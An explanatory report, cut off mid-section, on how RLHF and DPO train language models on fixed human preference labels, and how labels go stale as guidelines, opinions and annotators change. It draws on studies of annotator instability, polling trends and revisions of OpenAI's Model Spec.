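# AI alignment when human goals change: fixed annotations and the cost of redoing them

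## How human labels become a model's target

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, much of that effort relies on human judgment. Developers show people several answers to the same request, record which one they prefer, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Practitioners call the recorded judgments annotations or labels, and the people who make them annotators.

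Each label is made on a particular day, under the instructions in force at the time, and what people want from a model can change afterwards. This report calls that change in people's goals, as distinct from any change in the model, goal drift. Some critics in the alignment literature argue that the usual training methods treat human goals as settled, and that collecting the labels again after each change is too slow and too expensive to keep up. The strength of this criticism depends a good deal on how labels are used in training.

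### From guideline to preference pair

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict the next word or word fragment. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that this objective is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The paper describes how OpenAI turned its model GPT-3 into a better-behaved one, InstructGPT, and gives some detail about the people involved.

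OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that checked, among other things, how closely their judgments matched the researchers' own. The contractors worked from an annotation guideline, which is a set of written instructions on what to count as good or bad. The guideline for the final evaluations asked for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these criteria conflicted, truthfulness and harmlessness normally came first. An annotator could still rank a much more helpful answer higher if it was only slightly less truthful and harmless, but not in a "high stakes domain" such as therapy or medical advice.

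In one such request, a user writes that severe anxiety is affecting their work, relationships and sleep, and asks what they can do to start feeling better. *The Realignment Problem* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) prints two answers. One declines to help with mental health and suggests a professional. The other is sympathetic, makes clear that it does not come from a licensed provider, suggests grounding exercises such as deep breathing, and recommends professional care if the anxiety persists and a helpline in a crisis.

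Suppose a guideline requires the model not to discuss mental health at all. An annotator following it compares two responses to a mental health question and marks the one that refuses as better. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label form a preference pair.

### The reward model and reinforcement learning

The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, annotators write good answers and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. But writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write one.

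The second stage therefore uses comparisons. OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields several pairs (36 for nine responses), so there were about ten times as many pairs as prompts. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model meant to score responses the way the annotators would.

Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how choices arise. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

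$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r^*(x,y_1)}}{e^{r^*(x,y_1)} + e^{r^*(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r^*(x,y)$ is a hidden score for how good $y$ is as a response to $x$. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, which depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If the refusal scores one point higher than the coping advice, an annotator picks the refusal about 73% of the time.

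Nobody can observe $r^*$, so developers fit an estimate of it, $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable numbers. They choose $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, $y_w$ is the response the annotator preferred, and $y_l$ is the other one. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference between their scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs. The loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred response further above the other.

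In the third stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its supervised fine-tuned version, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Annotators are no longer involved, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used in this stage had no human labels. If the reward model has learned from the anxiety pair and others like it to score refusals highly on mental health questions, it will presumably do the same for questions about grief or insomnia that no annotator saw.

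### Direct preference optimization

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the reward model is hard to train well and that a bad one spoils everything that depends on it. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimization (DPO), which does without a reward model.

They start from the third stage of RLHF: maximize reward, minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. That problem has a known best solution,

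$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model answers $x$ with $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute. But the equation also runs backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

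$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

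Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $h(y)$ measures how much more or less probable the response $y$ has become since training began. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other, with a stronger adjustment when the model still ranks the pair in the wrong order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement than RLHF, and more stable. The simplification makes little difference when goals change, because both methods use the same preference pairs.

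The Bradley-Terry formula has a prompt, two responses and a score, and the DPO loss adds two models and a constant. Neither includes the date of a label, so a label from four years ago has the same weight in the average loss as one from last week.

Combining old and new labels in one dataset can make a change of mind look like a disagreement. Suppose 1,000 annotators have judged the anxiety pair, 700 under the old guideline, who all chose the refusal, and 300 under a new one, who all chose the advice. The best Bradley-Terry fit is a score gap of about 0.85 in favour of the refusal, the same gap that a single population split 70 to 30 would produce. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) similarly criticizes current techniques for treating differences between people as noise, so that the majority wins.

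The mathematics omits time, but time could be added. In their appendix, they rewrite the usual description of data collection so that each piece of feedback depends on a context as well as on the person and the example, partly because human behaviour varies over time. A developer could also write the date into the prompt $x$.

### One pair, two guidelines

Suppose the people responsible for the model decide that refusing anxious users does more harm than good. Under their new guideline, the model should give careful, supportive advice and refer users to professional care. The prompt and the two answers stay the same.

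| Guideline | Preferred response ($y_w$) | Other response ($y_l$) |
|---|---|---|
| Old: stay out of mental health | Refusal with a referral | Careful coping advice |
| New: give careful, supportive advice | Careful coping advice | Refusal with a referral |

The old label is now a stale label, one that the people or guideline it stands for would reverse or reject. Suppose training on it has doubled the probability of the refusal, relative to the reference model, and halved that of the advice. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the expression inside $\sigma$ is 0.69 and the loss on this pair is 0.41. Swapping the label raises the same model's loss to 1.10, reverses the direction of the training step and doubles its strength. The method can therefore learn the new goal if somebody supplies the new label, but further training on the old pair makes the refusal even more likely.

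The example is artificial, but real guidelines also change. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions for InstructGPT evolved during the project as they came to understand better what they wanted to measure. At one point they stopped asking annotators whether an output was potentially harmful, because the question required too much speculation about how someone would use it. The contractors who labelled the training data put helpfulness first, while the final evaluations put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The anxiety pair could easily have been labelled one way in training and the other way in evaluation. Putting helpfulness first favours the advice, but the evaluation guideline listed therapy as high-stakes, so an annotator who saw any risk in the advice had a reason to prefer the refusal.

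### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the criticism runs as follows.

1. Labels record what people wanted at one time, under one set of instructions.
2. What people want changes.
3. A model trained on the labels keeps to the recorded goals.
4. Restoring the fit takes new human labels.
5. New labels cost too much or arrive too late, the more so as models need more data.

If all five hold, a model aligned in this way falls behind the people it serves and stays behind.

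Parts of this chain appeared separately in 2023, in surveys mainly about other topics, so the whole chain has no single originator. *The Realignment Problem*, a preprint of November 2025, comes closest to stating all of it in one place, and does so to break the chain at the fourth link.

*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, a position paper by Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) that first circulated in 2024, claims that labels record a single moment and describes ordinary data collection as a "static snapshot" of human intent. Sen Sharma and colleagues use the term "digital fossil". Both terms slightly oversimplify, since a real dataset is more like a collection of undated snapshots. OpenAI's instructions changed while its contractors were working, and Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the comparison and reinforcement learning stages indefinitely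 with fresh data. However, Rafailov and colleagues remark that in practice one would like to reuse public preference datasets instead of gathering new judgments, and reuse lets labels age before a given model trains on them.

The least contested part is that human goals change. Casper and colleagues write that people have intricate, context-dependent preferences that "evolve over time" and are hard to model accurately. They call this a fundamental problem, meaning one that no method still recognizable as RLHF could fully overcome, though their appendix concedes that the classification is marginal here and that better modelling would help. They give change over time only one clause, so they seem to have named the problem and left it open. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) also describes human values as constantly evolving and calls for alignment methods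 that can adapt. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds a mathematical model on the assumption that values are neither fixed nor universal, and warns of value lock-in, in which AI systems hold people to their earlier values.

Yeh and colleagues expect trained models to keep working from old goals and outdated assumptions. They see this as the practical harm, and they worry most about healthcare, justice and safety. Sen Sharma and colleagues speak of a model's "frozen behavior". Strictly, only the numbers inside the model freeze when training stops, and its behaviour also depends on the prompt. Yao and colleagues point out that developers can put a goal directly into the prompt without changing any of these numbers, but doubt that this can completely revise the model's behaviour.

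Researchers disagree more about whether new human labels are needed. According to Sen Sharma and colleagues, standard algorithms such as DPO require a large new human-annotated dataset every time the rules change. They see this as the bottleneck, and their own method, TRACE, has a model re-sort the old preference pairs by a new written policy. Yeh and colleagues accept that people must keep giving feedback. They recommend collecting preferences at regular intervals, for instance on a fixed set of prompts, with most of the effort on the values that change fastest. They presumably think this is affordable, at least in part.

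Sen Sharma and colleagues call full re-annotation "economically prohibitive" and compare it to knocking down a skyscraper whenever the zoning code changes. The analogy assumes that a change in the rules condemns the whole building. Yeh and colleagues say only that tracking drift is challenging and resource-intensive. Casper and colleagues treat limited budgets as a fundamental constraint on human feedback, but they discuss the quality of one round of labels and don't mention repeating it. The idea that the burden of re-annotation grows as models need more data has the least support. The closest statement is a remark by Yao and colleagues that covering more types of task raises annotation costs. They were writing about datasets that teach models to follow instructions, and labelling new tasks is a different expense from relabelling old ones.

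## What counts as a change in human goals, and how fast it happens

An annotator who chose the refusal in the anxiety pair last year may choose the coping advice today. The switch could reflect a change in what people want from the model, or the annotator may have read something new about anxiety, received new instructions, or clicked the wrong button last year. These cases happen at very different speeds, and only some of them are changes in goals. Hardly anyone disputes that goals change, probably in part because the claim is loose enough to cover all of these cases.

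Drift can also happen inside a model, which is a separate problem. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal ask whether an AI system that starts out aligned gradually becomes misaligned as developers keep modifying it.

### Why the same pair gets a different label

At least six things can reverse a label. The table shows how each applies to the anxiety pair and gives a check that would help identify it.

| Reason | What happened to the anxiety pair | How to check |
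|---|---|---|
| Changed final goal | The company cared only about avoiding harm, and now also cares about relieving distress | Describe the possible outcomes and ask which ones people prefer |
| New facts or circumstances | A trial finds that breathing exercises almost never hurt anyone | Ask people to assume the old facts, and the old label returns |
| Rewritten guideline | "Stay out of mental health" becomes "give careful, supportive advice" | Hand the same annotators the old guideline, and the old label returns |
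| Different annotators | Nurses replace students, and are more comfortable with such advice | Ask the students again |
| Standards formed while judging | After reading forty refusals, an annotator decides that a refusal without a phone number is a bad answer | Compare judgments made before and after reading the other answers |
| Noise | The annotator was tired and misread the prompt | Ask several times within an hour, and the answers go both ways |

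These reasons overlap, because a company that rewrites its guideline has some further reason for doing so, perhaps a change in its goals, new evidence, or a lawyer's concern. The new text contains current instructions for annotators, but not the reason for the change.

Disagreement between annotators is also easy to mistake for noise. In the position paper *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) separate annotation errors, such as carelessness or misread instructions, from disagreements that reflect what people really think. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. A developer who hires a new team of annotators may therefore see many labels flip at once, and could mistake this for a change in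 people's goals even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Two meanings of "final"

Philosophers call a goal final when someone wants it for its own sake. In everyday speech, "final" means that something will not change, but the two properties are independent. Someone may start to care about animal welfare for its own sake at forty, having never thought about it before, so final goals are not always settled in advance. A company wants to avoid lawsuits only as a means of staying in business, yet that goal may last as long as the company does.

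Critics who object that alignment methods treat human goals as final mean that the methods treat them as settled. A reversed label is good evidence against that only if a goal was behind the reversal, and often it was not. People usually judge a response by what they expect to come of it. In a simplified form, the hidden score from the Bradley-Terry model might be

$$r(x,y) = \sum_o P(o \mid x,y)\, V(o)$$

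where $o$ is a possible outcome, $P(o \mid x,y)$ is how likely people think that outcome is if the model answers prompt $x$ with $y$, and $V(o)$ is how much they value the outcome for its own sake. Final goals are in $V$, and beliefs about the world are in $P$.

Suppose people give a value of 1 to a user feeling better, 0 to no change, and −5 to a user coming to harm. They believe the coping advice helps 30% of anxious users and harms 5%, while the refusal helps 10% and harms nobody. The advice scores 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 and the refusal scores 0.10, so they prefer the refusal. Then a careful trial shows that the advice harms only 1% of users. Its score rises to 0.25 and the label changes to favor the advice, although people's values have stayed the same.

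The label would also flip if people kept their old beliefs but came to see harm as less bad, with a value of −2 instead of −5. The advice would then score 0.20. The new preference pair looks the same in both cases, and a reward model trained on it learns one score that mixes belief and value.

The old label is out of date either way, but the two changes differ in which other labels they affect. The trial affects only pairs that depend on the safety of coping advice, whereas a new view of harm could affect any pair in which one response is riskier than the other, including pairs about medicines or electrical repairs. A developer who knew why one label had flipped would have a much better idea of where to look for others.

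### Labels that record opinions and labels that apply rules

Whether a label can stay valid after opinions change depends on what the annotator was asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own opinions, which a researcher needs in order to study how people perceive hate speech. In prescriptive annotation, they apply the one view set out in the guideline, whether or not they share it. A social media company needs labels of this kind to enforce its own content rules.

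To show how much this matters, they split 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered whether they personally felt that a post was hateful, another applied detailed guidelines, and a control group received only a short definition of hate speech. Agreement in the table is measured with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

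| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The annotators with detailed guidelines mostly set their own opinions aside. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether annotators would follow a rewritten set of guidelines, but people who follow one detailed rulebook this closely would presumably follow another. In the control group, a short definition did not increase agreement, so a dataset whose guideline is only a sentence or two probably contains annotators' opinions, whatever its creators intended.

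All the prescriptive labels that rest on a rule therefore go stale on the day somebody changes it, even if no annotator's opinion has changed. Descriptive labels go stale as people change their minds or as the population they represent changes, and the only way to find out is to ask again. A stale descriptive label from 2022 is still a good record of what its annotator thought then, but it fails as a stand-in for what people think now, which is how a trained model uses it.

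Developers of language models have used both kinds. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) sorts alignment datasets by this distinction. It classes Google's work on its chatbot LaMDA as prescriptive, because Google derived its definition of safety from its own AI principles and gave annotators detailed instructions. It classes Anthropic's early data on helpfulness and harmlessness as descriptive, because Anthropic mostly let its crowdworkers decide what those words meant. The categories overlap in practice. Even Google told annotators to use their common sense, and Röttger and colleagues accept that every guideline has gaps which annotators fill with their own judgment. A label from one of those gaps can become outdated for either reason.

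When a company changes one paragraph of its annotation guidelines, it usually can't look up which prescriptive labels depended on that paragraph, because annotators don't record which part of the guidelines they relied on. *Let Guidelines Guide You*, a 2024 paper on annotation methods, describes this link between rule and example as lost during annotation. It recommends storing the relevant guidelines with each example, and mentions an earlier project on antisemitism that required annotators to do so.

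### Standards that form during judging

The annotators discussed so far already had an opinion or a rule to apply, but people often don't know what they want until they have seen some answers. Shankar and colleagues (2024) call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine experienced programmers use EvalGen, a tool that uses a person's grades of a language model's outputs to build automatic checks for those outputs. The model's task was to pick out the people, companies and other named things in tweets.

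Five of the nine participants wanted to add new criteria once they saw unexpected kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started with the rule that everything the model picked out should be a proper noun, and gave a bad grade to any output with even one exception. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned the hashtag #Nike into the plain name Nike, and had to decide whether that was acceptable. One participant admitted to giving bad grades to outputs that seemed fine, just to be consistent with earlier grades, so those grades were arguably out of date when they were given.

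All this happened within a single sitting, and some participants stopped after ten grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two would have settled the participants' criteria. They argue that people fit their standards to the outputs they see, so a new model with different outputs would cause those standards to shift again. They compare this to courts, which never finish working out what a law means because new cases keep coming in. This seems plausible, but nobody in the study graded for long enough to test it.

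It is also unclear how much criteria drift reflects a change in what people care about. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that subject experts and lay users likewise added and refined criteria after seeing a model's outputs. It raises the question of whether such changes are genuine or only a reaction to quirks of those outputs. The two programmers with the proper-noun rule presumably wanted a usable list of names all along. They discovered how strict they needed to be, which is closer to making a vague goal precise than to replacing it.

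Something similar happens in companies, over weeks instead of minutes. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five practitioners who build products such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-center conversations. The practitioners described an open-ended cycle in which users run into a case nobody anticipated, the team adds a rule to the model's instructions, and another case appears. One had adjusted instructions for two months until "we just had to settle". Most of these new rules probably leave old labels valid, because a rule for an unanticipated case will seldom contradict a judgment about a different case.

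### Asking the same people again

Researchers can check whether people have changed by asking them the same question twice, but some people will answer differently even an hour later. If 10% of answers flip within an hour and 12% flip after a month, only the extra two percentage points are a sign of drift, and the rest is noise.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant study of this kind. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life the transplant would add, time on the waiting list, number of dependents, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the order of patients and features shuffled so that participants would not recognize them.

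The researchers recruited 1,410 people and planned five sessions for each. Many dropped out or failed attention checks, which left 404 people with at least three valid sessions, including 132 with all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and those who completed all five took a little over eight days.

On average, people gave a different answer to a repeated comparison about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favored the same patient, and less steady when the features conflicted. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes are not just random, because they depend on how hard a person found the choice and how many features they considered. That doesn't rule out noise, because people are more likely to waver at random over a close call than over an easy one. The stability score also combines repeats within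 a session with repeats across sessions, so the 6% to 20% includes answers that changed within minutes.

A second measure comes closer to measuring drift. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model of that person's choices, then measured how well the models from different sessions agreed on 10,000 new comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but noise at a constant level would not produce it.

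They then divided participants at the median on both measures. The most stable group, with steady answers and steady models, had 147 people, and the least stable group had 153. The other 104 were stable on only one measure. To see what this means for alignment, they trained a small neural network on each person's choices, using an approach adapted from DPO. Its error rate on unseen choices was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, but that model did worse for all groups.

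A network will predict erratic people badly even if they never change, so the gap alone is weak evidence of drift. The timing of the errors is stronger evidence. Keswani and colleagues trained networks on one session and tested them on the sessions that followed. In the least stable group, errors became more frequent the further a question was from the training session. This held for networks trained on sessions one, three and four, and narrowly missed statistical significance for session two. For everyone else, the increase was smaller. This is some evidence that labels can start to become outdated within days, but the researchers picked out this group partly because its members' models changed from session to session, so a network trained on one session was always likely to do worse on the next.

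The study lasted only days, and the researchers expect larger changes over longer periods. The patients were hypothetical, and the participants were laypeople with no experience of allocating organs. Most importantly, the choices don't show why people changed. The more stable participants came to rely more heavily on the feature they considered most important. They may have thought carefully and found a principle, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. A developer might want to follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second.

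In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate the same research idea twice, mixed in with AI-generated ideas, at a median interval of 23 days. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were so noisy that a person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that they had changed their mind. People who waited longer between ratings did not change noticeably more.

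Despite the title, this looks more like noise than drift. Although the researchers' ratings varied over the three weeks, the weight they gave to originality, clarity and other qualities when forming an overall judgment stayed about the same. These weights are closer to goals than the ratings are.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first round of ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers corrected for the higher rating of the unchanged idea. They see this as a warning against tuning a system to judgments from a single moment. The warning is fair, but the correction depends on the same uncertain 0.44.

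### Opinion over decades

Changes in widely held values take longer to show up, but repeated opinion polls can track them. Gallup, an American polling company, has asked US adults some of the same questions for half a century or more. Support for legal recognition of same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. Approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, or about 1.4 points a year. Opinion on abortion has moved much less. The share of Americans who want it illegal in all circumstances was 22% in 1975 and 19% in 2021, a change of less than 0.1 points a year, although the share who want it legal in all circumstances rose from 21% to 32%.

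The two marriage questions are famous because opinion moved so far, so they are probably near the top of the range. Even so, if 100 representative Americans had labelled a preference pair that depended on their view of same-sex marriage, a net total of fewer than two labels would have become outdated per year. More may have flipped, with changes in opposite directions cancelling out. Some of the change also came from younger people replacing older ones. In that case nobody's label flipped, but the labels no longer represented the current population.

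Using the majority view as the label makes the change more abrupt. Support for same-sex marriage passed 50% around 2011, so a label recording the majority view in 1996 would have stayed correct for about fifteen years and then become outdated more or less all at once.

Polls are a limited guide to preference data because they ask about contested moral and political questions, while many preference pairs are about whether code works or an email is too long. A shift in opinion also isn't always a shift in final goals. Some people who came to support same-sex marriage may have valued fairness all along and changed their minds about what it required. If so, final goals changed more slowly than poll results did.

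### Revisions of written policies

Companies change their rules much faster. OpenAI publishes a policy called the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) and *Model Release Notes*.

| Date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | First version |
| 12 February 2025 | Major update, with more emphasis on customization, transparency and the freedom to explore ideas |
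| 12 September 2025 | New ranking of whose instructions take priority; principles for models that act on a user's behalf; a new style of refusal |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on self-harm extended to signs of delusion and mania; new section on supporting users' ties to the wider world |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | More on how the assistant should relate to teenagers; guidance on false premises and on being clear about the model's limits; removal of advice meant for older models |

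The last four revisions came within a little over eleven months. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has revised its equivalent less often but more drastically. In May 2023 it published a constitution for Claude that was mostly a list of short principles, and in January 2026 it replaced this with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them.

Few of OpenAI's revisions look like changes in final goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that updates usually follow public feedback, problems noticed during development, changes in the company's wider safety rules, or new products and capabilities. It also gives an example in which circumstances changed but the goal of correct answers did not. The Model Spec used to advise models to show their work before answering a hard calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training, so the advice is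 no longer needed. The principles for teenagers seem to be a similar case. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies them on the grounds that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. An older label that ignored the user's age may still be right for adults but wrong for a fifteen-year-old.

The number of revisions is a poor measure of the drift rate, which is the share of labels that go stale per year. The release notes describe each change but don't include an estimate of how many old judgments it would reverse. A rule about mania affects only a small part of what people discuss with a chatbot. The new refusal style of September 2025 probably matters more. It replaces some refusals with what OpenAI calls safe completion, which is meant to be more helpful and open near a safety boundary. The label on any old pair in which a flat refusal won,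 such as the anxiety pair under its old guideline, may now be wrong.

The dates are also approximate. OpenAI says it tries to write the Model Spec for a point between the present and three months ahead, so the text can be ahead of the models. It can also be behind them. OpenAI announced on 3 October 2025 that it was updating GPT-5 to respond better to users in distress, and the expanded mental health guidance appeared in the Model Spec more than three weeks later.

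On this evidence, the fastest changes in labels have the least to do with final goals. People revise their standards within minutes of seeing new outputs, and contradict themselves within days on hard choices. Changing the annotators can reverse labels as soon as the new team starts work. Companies revise their written policies every few months. These revisions are probably the most serious problem for fixed labels, because the company intends the change and wants the model to follow it, but each revision affects only part of the data. Widely shared moral views seem to change most slowly, by one or two percentage points a year when they are moving quickly and close to zero otherwise.

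## Why a model trained on fixed labels falls behind

When a company rewrites its guideline, the model it released last spring will keep answering anxious users as before unless somebody gives it the new rule. The third premise, that a trained model keeps to the recorded goals, is close to true of a model that nobody updates, but much less certain for one that is given current instructions each time it answers.

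### How old labels end up in behaviour

Training fits a model's behaviour to the recorded labels, so the loss doesn't change if annotators later change their minds. After release, the model's parameters usually stay fixed until the next round of training. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning (training a model in successive rounds), describes traditional RLHF as a single pass over a static dataset. Developers can incorporate later changes only by repeating the whole procedure.

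This account probably overstates the role of preference labels. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during training and asked each copy 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change in the answers came early, during supervised fine-tuning. When one small Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first tenth of that stage. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, its probability of supporting immigration rose by 15 points and its probability of giving a neutral answer barely rose.

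Preference training then changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which seems a little strong, since one method raised support for climate action by 27 points and another by 20. Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in standard datasets usually express nearly the same values, so models can learn little about values from them. When they built pairs with a clear contrast, preference training did reshape the model's stances.

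Outdated goals can therefore remain in the demonstration answers even after the preference pairs are relabelled. In the WildChat experiment, the newer model probably picked up its neutrality from recorded conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to answer cautiously. The two answers in each new preference pair also need to differ on the point that has changed. Those in the anxiety pair do, but a model would learn almost nothing about the new guideline from two equally cautious answers with different wording.

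Some outdated assumptions come from a model's training text rather than from labels. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned mainly from text written before the COVID-19 pandemic and so could repeat assumptions about remote work that people have since dropped.

### Do current models lag?

The best measurements use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about religion, family, politics and tolerance in repeated waves since 1981. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four recent models to estimate how people in 40 countries would answer ten of its questions, then compared the estimates with the real answers from each wave on a two-dimensional map of cultural values. When the prompt named a country but no year, the estimates were fairly close to the country's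 latest position. On average, though, the wave closest to each estimate was 4.5 years older than the latest survey for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 4.7 for Qwen3.6-Plus, 6.0 for GPT-5.5 and 7.0 for Claude Opus 4.8.

These figures partly reflect how lag was measured. The wave closest to a model's estimate can be the latest one or an older one, but never a future one, so any error in the estimate can only add to the apparent lag. Because most of the countries had three waves and the rest had four, a model that picked waves at random would be 1.1 to 1.2 waves behind on average. The actual figures were 0.67 to 0.97 waves, and the uncertainty range around Claude's figure includes the average for random picks.

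Two other findings from Daryani and colleagues are harder to dismiss. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt barely brought the models' estimates closer to that year's answers. When the prompts named a different year for each survey wave, the estimates changed too little. In the ten countries where answers had moved in a clear direction, the models reproduced a median of 45% to 68% of the change.

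More reassuringly, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) had already found in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed more with the latest survey wave than with the two before it. They used 75 questions that appeared in all three waves and compared the models with countries whose opinions the models matched well. They suggest that the latest wave matched best partly because most of the people who gave feedback on the models were contemporaries, whose views were close to recent public opinion.

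The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the models of Daryani and colleagues also fit the latest wave best when averaged over countries. Labels from contemporary annotators would also produce a model that matches recent opinion at first and falls behind as the labels age. But the latest wave ended around 2023, so neither study shows how well the models match people now. The studies also don't separate the effect of labels from that of ordinary training text. And a model that describes a society inaccurately may still treat its users as they would like.

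### Why a test of the same age looks fine

Developers commonly hold back some of their labelled pairs to test whether the trained model agrees with them. The same annotators produce the test and training labels, in the same weeks and under the same guideline, so both sets become outdated at the same time.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs and a new guideline reverses the labels on 100 of them. One model follows the old guideline perfectly, and another follows the new one perfectly.

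| | Score on old test labels | Score on updated test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the old guideline | 100% | 90% |
| Model that follows the new guideline | 90% | 100% |

A developer who picks the model that scores best on the old test will pick the wrong one. Repeating the test every month wouldn't help, because the outdated model would score 100% each time.

Tests of factual knowledge already have this problem. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) checked five widely used sets of factual questions against current information. Among the questions whose answers can change over time, between 24% and 64% of the official answers were out of date, depending on the set, so a model could lose marks for giving the current answer. Researchers can look up a fact such as who holds an office now, but they have to ask people whether they still prefer a model to refuse a given request.

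*Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) describes the same risk in institutions that score an AI system's output against their own policies. Scoring built around the first year's policy may be systematically wrong by the third year, even if the system has not changed. The paper proposes recording which version of the policy each score refers to. Recording the version of the rule behind each test label would at least show which results rest on a withdrawn rule. Keswani and colleagues could see errors rise over time only because they tested their networks on sessions held after those used for training.

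### Adding new labels to old ones

Developers who notice a change may simply collect some new labels and add them to the dataset. Suppose annotators under the old guideline preferred response A to response B 90% of the time, and annotators under the new one prefer A only 20% of the time. If all the labels concern the same pair and carry equal weight, the best-fitting preference for A is the overall average:

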